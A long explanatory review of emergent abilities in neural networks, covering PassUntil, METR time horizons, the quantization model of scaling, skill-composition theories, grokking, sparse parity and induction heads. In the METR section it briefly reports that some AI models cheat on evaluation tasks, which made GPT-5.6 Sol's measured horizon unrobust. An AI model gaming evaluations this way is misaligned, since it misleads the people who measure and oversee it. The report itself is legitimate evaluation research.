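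Hu and colleagues measured very small success rates without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer the same question repeatedly, choosing tokens with some randomness, until it gets $r$ correct answers. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. For example, with $r = 1$, a model that first succeeds on its 4,000th attempt has an estimated rate of 0.025%. They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stop after about 100,000 attempts, so the method can detect rates down to roughly 0.001%.

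They prove that $r/K$ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed result most probable. But this estimate is too high on average, because a lucky early success raises it a lot. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7% with $r = 1$ and about 0.2% with $r = 2$. With $r = 1$ the relative error is larger for lower rates, so the estimate makes the smallest models look better than they are and flattens the curve.

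To test whether success rates are predictable, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and predicted the largest model's score from the scores of the others. If the formula for $S(N)$ is right, $\log(-\log S)$ plotted against $\log N$ is a straight line. On three tasks it nearly was. One of these was Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emoji. Earlier work had presented this task as a typical example of a jump. The 2.4-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.26% of the time, which an ordinary test could easily have recorded as zero.

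In the headline PassUntil result, the predicted success rate on short programs was 5.987% and the measured rate was 5.990%, a relative error of only 0.05%. This was the best of four predictions made by fitting a separate curve to every question. The others were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next, so these were short extrapolations. PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where the 25% success rate from guessing hides any small gains.

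Some tasks didn't follow the formula even with this finer measurement. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On three of them, one or both of the two smallest models never succeeded within 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success grew faster with model size than the formula allows, which they call *accelerated emergence*. They prove that if each step of a task follows the formula, success on the whole task grows more slowly as the hardest step becomes the bottleneck, so a need for several correct steps can't explain the acceleration.

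Hu and colleagues suggest instead that the network contains more than one mechanism for the task, and that a better one takes over as the network grows. A curve with two mechanisms fit the results more closely, but it has more constants to adjust, and each task had only 20 questions. They call their own check of this idea superficial. Some thresholds also remain when researchers plot continuous scores against loss, which is further evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps.

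### Tasks that need every step to be right

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that many jumps disappear under a different score, but denies that this makes them all mirages. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% over a short period. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, especially those that need long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin everything after it. For these tasks, exact match is the right score, and its steep rise has practical consequences.

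Barak argues that often nobody knows how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it, so forecasters can't always predict a jump by tracking the smooth quantity underneath. Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we might not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

He also describes a case, the parity problem, where the loss itself drops abruptly. A network is given a string of bits and must classify the number of 1s in certain positions as odd or even, without being told which positions count. During training, the error and the loss both fall suddenly, while the weights on the relevant positions grow gradually. Replacing the error rate with a continuous score such as the loss would not remove the jump, and one would have to examine the weights to see the gradual progress.

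In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives several reasons why these abilities are notable. The mirage argument applies mainly to his claim that one can't predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. It doesn't affect his points that developers train models only to predict the next word and that the full range of abilities is unknown because nobody has tested every possible task.

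### Reinforcement learning, where the reward need not rise smoothly

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and there is generally no equivalent of a language model's loss. Researchers usually report the mean return, which is the average total reward in one play of a game. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) explain in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that the mean return can improve unevenly because of how a game awards points. In the video game StarPilot, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. It has to learn to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but then needs little more skill to average 15 or 20.

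They propose to measure performance in units of compute instead. The *intrinsic performance* of an agent is the smallest amount of training compute with which a model of any size in the same family can reach the same return. If the cheapest way to an average of 15 points takes 10¹⁷ FLOP, then every agent with that average has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁷, however much compute its own training took. They found that intrinsic performance $I$ depends on the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of interactions with the game, $T$, roughly as

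$$\frac{1}{I^{\gamma}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}},$$

where the other letters are constants. The formula closely resembles the scaling laws for language models. It held in three simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a digit-recognition task, once they left out the earliest part of training.

Intrinsic performance can't show a jump. For a model of the best size for its compute budget, it equals training compute by definition, so a graph of one against the other is a straight line even if the return suddenly doubles. The measure helps determine how large a model should be for a given budget, but Hilton and colleagues note that it can't be used on its own to extrapolate to performance levels no agent has yet reached.

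In two of the games, they also found an ordinary score that follows a power law. In CoinRun, where the agent either gets the coin or doesn't, this score is the ratio of failures to successes. Ten times the compute cut the ratio by a factor of 2.5 in the easy mode and 3 in the hard mode. If this held over the whole range, the success rate would rise very gradually, along a logistic curve with a width of four to five orders of magnitude of compute. But they fitted the relation only to agents that already succeeded at least two-thirds of the time.

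Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, rated agents with the Elo system used to rank chess players. They ran each pair of agents on the same set of levels and gave a win to whichever had the higher return. In the games StarPilot and Craftax, the Elo rating of the best agents rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. A line fitted to budgets of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP predicted the win rate at 10¹⁸ FLOP to within about 6 percentage points. Extrapolations of mean return were much less accurate, and in Craftax mean return didn't fit a straight line even within the original range.

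In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added 224 Elo points, enough to beat the weaker agent on about 78% of levels. But the ratings rise smoothly partly because they use only the order of the returns, not their size, so a rating doesn't show what an agent can do. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and also found irregular progress at small budgets. Between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, the agents learned to enter the game's dungeon but stopped fighting, and for a while a smaller network did better than a larger one.

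### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale on which steep curves for single tasks are compatible with steady overall growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long skilled professionals take over each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI agent, it then fits a logistic curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The *50% time horizon*, $h$, is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance. According to a note by METR (2026) on its modelling assumptions, the length at which the chance of success is $p$ is

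$$h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the slope of the curve. With a slope of 1 and a horizon of two hours, for instance, the agent has an 80% chance on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks.

The $p^L$ formula gives a simple picture of how this could work. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step of a task. It then has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If the error rate halves, this length doubles to 138 steps. So if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the horizon keeps doubling at the same intervals. Meanwhile, as the error rate repeatedly halves from 4% to 0.25%, the success rate on a 138-step task rises from 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50% and 71%.

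Real agents' errors are less random than this. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR typically runs each task six times. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only 3% of tasks. The fitted curve is therefore gradual largely because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the chance of success on any one task probably rises more steeply.

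The horizons have grown quickly. On the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a horizon of 1 hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 5 hours and 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) cites about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is within the range METR could measure. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with those tasks.

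The set had too few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Some models also cheat. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

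The measurement scale can also create a jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, required a much larger improvement.

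The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time, which recent estimates put at around four months, changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the human times were off by as much as two people's times typically differ.

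It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond tasks that a computer can check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are much shorter and that the gap is widening. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of them useful.

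## How smooth overall progress can consist of many separate jumps

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but its scores on single tasks sometimes jump, and changing the scoring rule doesn't remove every jump. The smooth curve could be an average over a huge number of small jumps that happen at different model sizes. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a mathematical theory.

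### Learning skills in order of use

The theory makes three assumptions:

1. Predicting text takes a large number of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or carrying out a procedure. A network either has a given skill or lacks it. The paper calls these skills *quanta*, after the packets of energy in physics.
2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger network has the same skills as a smaller one, plus some more.
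3. The frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law.

In symbols, the probability that a random token calls for the $k$-th most common skill is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that each token depends on exactly one skill. If the network has that skill, the average loss on the token is $a$, and if not, it is a higher value $b$. A network with the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

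$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. The part of the loss above the floor $a$ therefore falls as a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes up $c$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters can hold about $N/c$ skills, so this part of the loss also falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

The amount of data can limit learning too. Suppose a network needs $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ that use skill $k$, so the rarest skill the network can learn is skill $n$, where $Dp_n = \tau$. Then $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss above the floor falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

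For example, if $\alpha = 1$, the probability of needing skill $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$, so the most common skill covers 61% of cases and the second 15%. A network with the 10 most common skills fails on about 6% of cases, and one with the 100 most common fails on about 0.6%. The number of skills grows tenfold with ten times the parameters, but only about threefold with ten times the data.

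### Tasks that need one skill and tasks that need several

Now suppose someone tests these networks only on questions that need skill 50, which make up 0.02% of all cases. When a network goes from 49 skills to 50, its overall failure rate barely falls, from 1.23% to 1.20%, but its score on this test jumps from the minimum to the maximum.

Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics, calling a task *monogenic* if it depends on one skill and *polygenic* if it depends on several. In their theory, each skill adds a little to the result on a polygenic task. Other tasks fail unless every skill they need is present. The table compares all three kinds in the same example.

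| Skills learned | Share of all cases failed | Test of skill 50 | Test with equal numbers of questions on skills 20, 50 and 200 | Test in which every question needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 49 | 1.23% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 50 | 1.20% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 200 | 0.30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This may explain why some BIG-Bench tasks improved gradually and others jumped. Tasks that improved gradually would draw on skills that are far apart in the order of learning, while tasks that jumped would draw on one skill or a few that are close together. But the explanation is hard to refute, because with enough skills per task the theory can fit almost any rising curve.

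### A test on 500 small tasks

To check that the mechanism works in a real network, Michaud and colleagues created a dataset with 500 tasks. The first 500 bits of each input specified the task, and the other 100 were the data. Each task was an odd-or-even problem like Barak's, with an answer that depended on its own set of three data bits. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4, so the most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

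They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and also varied the amount of data from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell roughly as a power law as either increased. But the networks learned each task only above a rough threshold of network size or data. They learned the tasks broadly in order of frequency. The pattern was noisier for network size than for data, possibly because the random starting weights affected which tasks a network learned.

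The experiment shows that many jumps can add up to a smooth curve in a trained network, but it can't show that language works this way, because the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

### The search for skills in a language model

Michaud and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of open language models trained on about 300 billion tokens. They recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that convert tokens into numbers). For the six smallest models, average loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found. They left out the largest model because it didn't fit the trend. With an exponent this small, rare skills matter far more than in the example above. A network with a million skills would still lack the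 required skill in about 30% of cases.

The losses did not fall into two groups, one high and one low, as they should if each token depended on a single on-or-off skill. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes, which the theory can explain only if these tokens draw on several skills. On some tokens, it fell at only one size. These tokens are the best candidates for depending on a single skill, but with one training run per size, a sharp drop could also be noise.

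To look for the skills, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. For each token, they computed the gradient, a list of how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Two predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients, so the team grouped the tokens by this similarity. Many of the 400 groups made sense, including one in which the next token continues a numbered sequence. Most groups contained predictions of the same word or symbol, but the predictions in a group usually also had a similar reason behind them.

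The theory also predicts the sizes of the groups. If a group's size reflects how often its skill is needed, sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of $\alpha + 1$, or 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty the team puts at 0.2 or more. This is a weak test. The value of 0.083 for $\alpha$ comes from the whole average loss, but the derivation concerns only the part above the floor, which falls with an exponent of 0.348 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. Using 0.348 instead gives a predicted exponent of 1.35 for group sizes, which fits the measurement at least as well. The grouping method also assigns each token to one skill, even though the loss curves suggest that most tokens need several.

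### Which assumptions remain unverified

Michaud and colleagues assume that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces, and they call this "probably" their riskiest assumption. They admit that an underlying smooth process might be a simpler explanation than a great many hidden jumps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which extends the theory, suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel rather than one after another. In that case, even scores on a test of a single skill would improve over a range of network sizes.

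No one has proven, either, that a larger network keeps the skills of a smaller one and adds to them, since it might solve the same problems in a different way. Some skills also probably depend on others, as long multiplication depends on addition, but the theory treats skills as independent, so that only their frequency determines the order in which a network learns them.

The relation between parameters and data looks doubtful as well. The theory predicts that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, because the data exponent, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, is always smaller than the parameter exponent, $\alpha$. Kaplan and colleagues found the reverse, and the corrected Chinchilla formula has a data exponent of 0.366, where the theory predicts 0.258. The exponents first published for Chinchilla (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data) were much closer to the prediction, but they contained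 the fitting error. One likely reason is that the theory treats parameters and data as separate limits on learning, while in practice larger networks learn more from the same data.

### Combining skills

If real tasks need several skills at once, the number of combinations matters more than the number of skills. Arora and Goyal (2023) ask in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* how quickly a network should improve at these combinations. They take the scaling laws as given and make no assumptions about what happens inside the network.

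Arora and Goyal first explain why a small fall in loss can matter a lot. Most of a large model's loss comes from the inherent unpredictability of text, and only about 0.15 of Chinchilla's 1.97 is avoidable. Halving the avoidable part would reduce the total by just 4%, but that part reflects the model's misunderstandings. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a 50% chance has an avoidable loss of 0.69 on that question.

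In their theory, text consists of short passages, and understanding each one requires $k$ skills drawn at random from a large set. Multiple-choice questions test whether a network has understood a passage. The network's competence in a skill is its success rate on passages that need that skill, and its competence in a pair of skills is its success rate on passages that need both. Competence is therefore a matter of degree, unlike in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

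Suppose each passage uses $k$ random skills, and a network makes serious mistakes on 10% of passages while a larger one makes them on 5%. If the passages are joined in pairs, the larger network fails on at most 10% of the joined passages, since each contains a mistake if either half does. Each joined passage uses $2k$ random skills, or equivalently $k$ random pairs of skills. The larger network's error rate on passages with $k$ pairs is therefore no higher than the smaller network's on passages with $k$ single skills. So the theory guarantees the larger network the same competence in pairs of skills as it guarantees the smaller one in single skills. Joining passages in fours extends the result to sets of four skills.

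The difficult part of the proof is that the mistakes might all fall on passages that need the same few skills. We could then infer little about any particular skill from a low average error rate. Because each passage needs a random set of skills, Arora and Goyal can limit how concentrated the mistakes are, whichever passages the network fails on. They get a guarantee of the form "at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of at most 16%".

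They estimate that ten times the parameters and ten times the data roughly halve the avoidable loss. After one such increase, the network should be as good with pairs of skills as it was with single skills, and after another, it should be as good with sets of four. In their abstract, they call this "very similar scaling", which is generous because ten times as much of both means 100 times the compute. With the corrected constants, about seven times as much of each is enough, but that is still about 50 times the compute. These rates of improvement are guaranteed minimums, so real networks could improve faster.

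The theory predicts that larger combinations of skills arrive later, but it doesn't require any single ability to appear suddenly. Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" describes most tasks better. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, over 25 times the number of tokens in Llama 3's training text. Their more surprising conclusion is that a network that could handle even a tenth of these sets would have to be combining skills in ways it had never seen.

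The argument depends heavily on skills being chosen at random. In real text, some skills nearly always occur together and others almost never do. The paper partly allows for this by dividing text into areas such as finance or science, but it then can't predict how fast a network improves in each area.

### Shape, colour and size

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) observed diffusion models starting to produce new combinations of properties in a small experiment. These models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each figure was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. The training images included only four: the large red circle and the three figures that differ from it in one property. During training, the researchers repeatedly asked the models to draw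 the other four.

Around the 20th pass through the data, the network began to draw figures that differed from the large red circle in two properties. The small blue triangle, which differs in all three, appeared suddenly around the 40th pass. By then the network had long been able to produce rough shapes and sizes, but it still had trouble changing the colour.

The score for an image was the product of three probabilities, given by separate classifiers that judged whether the shape, colour and size were right. If two of these are 100% and the third is 5%, the product is 5%, while the average is 68%. During training, the average rose steadily and the product jumped. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo would attribute the jump to the scoring rule. Okawa and colleagues instead call the smooth curve misleading, in line with Barak's view of tasks that need every part to be right.

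They also give a formula for the effect. If a network has a probability $p$ of acquiring each missing ability at each training step, the chance that it has all $n$ of them after $t$ steps is

$$\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With $p = 5\%$, the chance of having a single ability passes 50% after 14 steps. The chance of having both of two abilities passes 50% after 24 steps, all four of four after 36, and all eight of eight after 49. Each doubling of the number of abilities adds only about 12 steps.

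According to Okawa and colleagues, learning is much sharper when a task combines more abilities, but this is true only in relative terms. The rise from a 10% to a 90% chance takes about 43 steps with one ability and 58 with eight. Requiring eight abilities adds a long flat stretch at the start, which makes the later rise look sudden. On a logarithmic time axis, the rise is narrower with eight abilities, covering a factor of 3 in time compared with 22 for one.

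The researchers also varied how many images of one type were in the training set. About 10 were enough for the network to learn to change colours, but it learned to change shapes only once the number of relevant images passed a threshold. This resembles the assumption in Michaud and colleagues' theory that a skill needs $\tau$ examples, although $\tau$ evidently differs between skills.

These jumps all occurred during training, and it is still a hypothesis that the same effect partly explains jumps with model size. In a test on celebrity photographs, with gender, smile and hair colour as the three properties, the network mostly learned the combinations in the expected order, but it mastered one new combination before those in its training set.

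### Questions that get worse before they get better

A network with one of the two skills a question needs can do worse than a network with neither, whereas in the theories so far, learning something new never hurts. A network that has learned some physics but ignores the word "not" in the question will confidently choose the wrong answer, while a network with neither skill would guess right some of the time.

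Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, think that such effects can hide progress. They tested 56 open models on six multiple-choice tasks known for jumps in performance, including MMLU and BIG-Bench's arithmetic questions. They grouped each task's questions by difficulty and scored the answers with a version of the Brier score.

As training compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, in a U-shaped curve. Performance on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again. Up to a certain amount of compute, the two trends roughly cancelled out. For example, if the probability of the right option rises from 25% to 40% on half the questions and falls from 25% to 10% on the other half, the average stays at 25%. The overall score began to climb at about the point where performance on the easiest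 questions started to improve for the second time.

Their score is continuous, so the curves should be smooth if the mirage argument is right. The overall curve for questions in Persian was smooth, but those for MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

The proposed causes are less convincing than the curves. For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to solve a similar but easier problem. Their example is an MMLU question about which way heat "doesn't" flow. Small models gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer and 29% to the answer that would be right without the negation. But they also gave 29% to another wrong answer, which overlooking the negation doesn't explain. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, but that effect occurs in networks just large enough to fit all their training data, whereas language models usually see most of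 their text only once or a few times.

The way they sorted the questions is also a problem, because they called a question hard if the models below the threshold did badly on it, and then plotted the scores of those same models. The smallest models give all the options similar probabilities. Somewhat larger ones are biased towards certain options, which are right on some questions and wrong on others. Sorting by their results puts the questions where the biases happen to be right in the easy group and the rest in the hard group, so the two curves would move apart even if the biases had nothing to do with difficulty. Once larger models began to answer on some other basis, both groups' scores would drift back towards the average, producing a U for the hard questions and an upside-down U for the easy ones. One could test this by sorting the questions with half of the models and plotting the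 scores of the other half, ideally from different developers so that the two halves don't share the same biases.

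## Sudden learning within one training run, and differences between runs

A single network can improve suddenly during training, and this is relevant to scale because every training step uses the same amount of compute. If a network fails a task after 9,000 steps and solves it after 10,000, the change took only 11% more compute. Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can save hundreds of snapshots of one run and examine what changed between them. They can't do this across the 13-fold gap in size between the two largest versions of GPT-3.

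### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to complete arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network was trained on half the entries and had to predict the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input carried no information about order, such as 5 coming after 4. The network was a transformer, the type used in language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters.

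Within 1,000 steps, the network got nearly all the training entries right, which it could do by memorising them. On the other half of the table, it made little progress until about step 100,000 and got nearly everything right only towards step 1,000,000. The researchers called this late success grokking. The rise looks sudden on their graph because the time axis is logarithmic. On a linear axis, it would take up about 90% of the run.

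The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of ways to reorder five objects, when the network was trained on between 25% and 30% of the entries, each one-point reduction in that percentage increased the typical time before it generalised by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, the scores on training and held-out entries rose more or less together. For one formula, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the networks memorised the training entries but did not generalise, even with 95% of the table.

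### The algorithm beneath the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

The trained network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a whole number $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. If the two numbers have the angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the network gets the cosine of $\alpha+\beta$ by a standard identity:

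$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The network computes the sine similarly. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right. With only one value of $k$, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called its key frequencies. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency scores much lower at others.

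The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly worsening the predictions.

They then went back through the training run with two new measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept, so it tracks how well the algorithm works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the network's loss on its training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it tracks how well the network does from memory.

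| Passes through the data | Training loss | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The algorithm formed gradually over 8,000 passes, while the ordinary losses stayed flat. The loss on new pairs dropped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which need larger weights than the algorithm does. That last phase spans a 1.5-fold range of compute, compared with an estimated twentyfold range for GPT-3's three-digit addition. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the drop, because the drop appears in the loss itself.

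Restricted loss is little use as a warning, though, because researchers can calculate it only once they know which frequencies the finished network uses. Its curve also bends where the jump begins, so hidden progress is smoother than visible progress but not perfectly smooth. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will come.

Even a closely related task can need a different measure. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the number of dominant frequencies tracked grokking well for addition, but another measure was better for multiplication. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks trained on multiplication seemed to need all the frequencies only because researchers had analysed them with waves suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one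 fixed number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, they find that the network uses only a few frequencies, as networks do for addition.

The long delay can also vary for the same task. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, text and molecules, and removed it on arithmetic. They trace it to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but loss on new examples is low only in a middle range. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training data first and generalise only once the weights have shrunk. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking even in linear regression, which has no hidden layers to reorganise.

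The role of weight decay is less clear. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other restraint on the weights, but Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay. This difference may arise because Power's team usually trained on small random batches, and found that this sort of noise helps networks generalise, while Nanda's team used all the training pairs at every step.

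### Sparse parity and progress in the gradient

In the parity problem that Barak described on his blog, the loss also drops abruptly. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The network has to find which $k$ of the $n$ bits in a string determine the label, odd or even. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50. A guess with two bits right and one wrong predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close.

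Most of their networks made no visible progress for a long time, and then their error fell rapidly. The networks do not seem to have been searching at random, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. How long a run took also depended mostly on its random starting weights, and much less on which examples it then saw.

Barak and colleagues show that the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, carries useful information from the start. The gradient's average over all inputs differs slightly between the relevant and irrelevant bits, and training gradually amplifies the difference.

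A simplified case shows why the final rise is so fast. The bits are +1 or −1, and the network multiplies three weighted sums, each covering a different third of the input and containing one relevant bit. If training rewards only agreement between the output and the label, and the weight on each relevant bit is $w$, the average push on that weight is proportional to the product of the other two relevant weights, $w^2$. The irrelevant weights get no average push. A relevant weight that starts at 0.01 then takes 90 units of time to reach 0.1, and only 9 more to reach 1. Accuracy stays near 50% until the relevant weights are large enough to stand out from the rest. For an idealised network of this kind, Barak and colleagues prove that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time before the network succeeds.

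On the same task, two set-ups with many neurons that each raised their input to the power $k$ had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the start. Whether learning looks abrupt therefore depends on the network's design as well as the task.

### Induction heads

Grokking and parity involve artificial problems. The best-known transition during the training of language models is the formation of *induction heads*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count induction heads among the early discoveries about how these models work internally.

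An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Dalloway". This takes two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. The first, in a lower layer, records at each position which token came just before. The second finds a position where that record matches the current token and copies the token there.

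Olsson, Elhage and colleagues connected this circuit to learning from context in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than tokens near its beginning. This difference grew sharply during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed and the loss curve had a visible bump. Because the timing could be a coincidence, they also changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to form, and the improvement came earlier. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed much of the ability to learn from context.

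This is better evidence of a real reorganisation than a jump in a test score, because researchers can identify the new component and test what it does. For large models, however, the evidence is mainly that the two changes happen together. A large model may also learn from context in other ways that develop more gradually.

### Looking for transitions beneath a smooth loss

The loss shows no bumps during most of a language model's training, but smaller transitions might still be happening. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tracked BERT-type models, which learn by filling in missing words. When the researchers discouraged attention patterns that follow grammar, the model improved in steps, first with long stretches of context and then with shorter ones. Its performance on phrases changed abruptly, while its loss on ordinary held-out text declined smoothly.

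*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes a similar claim about a network with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. The researchers had it generate text at intervals during training, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and the variety of wrong words peaked and then fell sharply. The loss curve stayed smooth, and all five training runs showed the same pattern.

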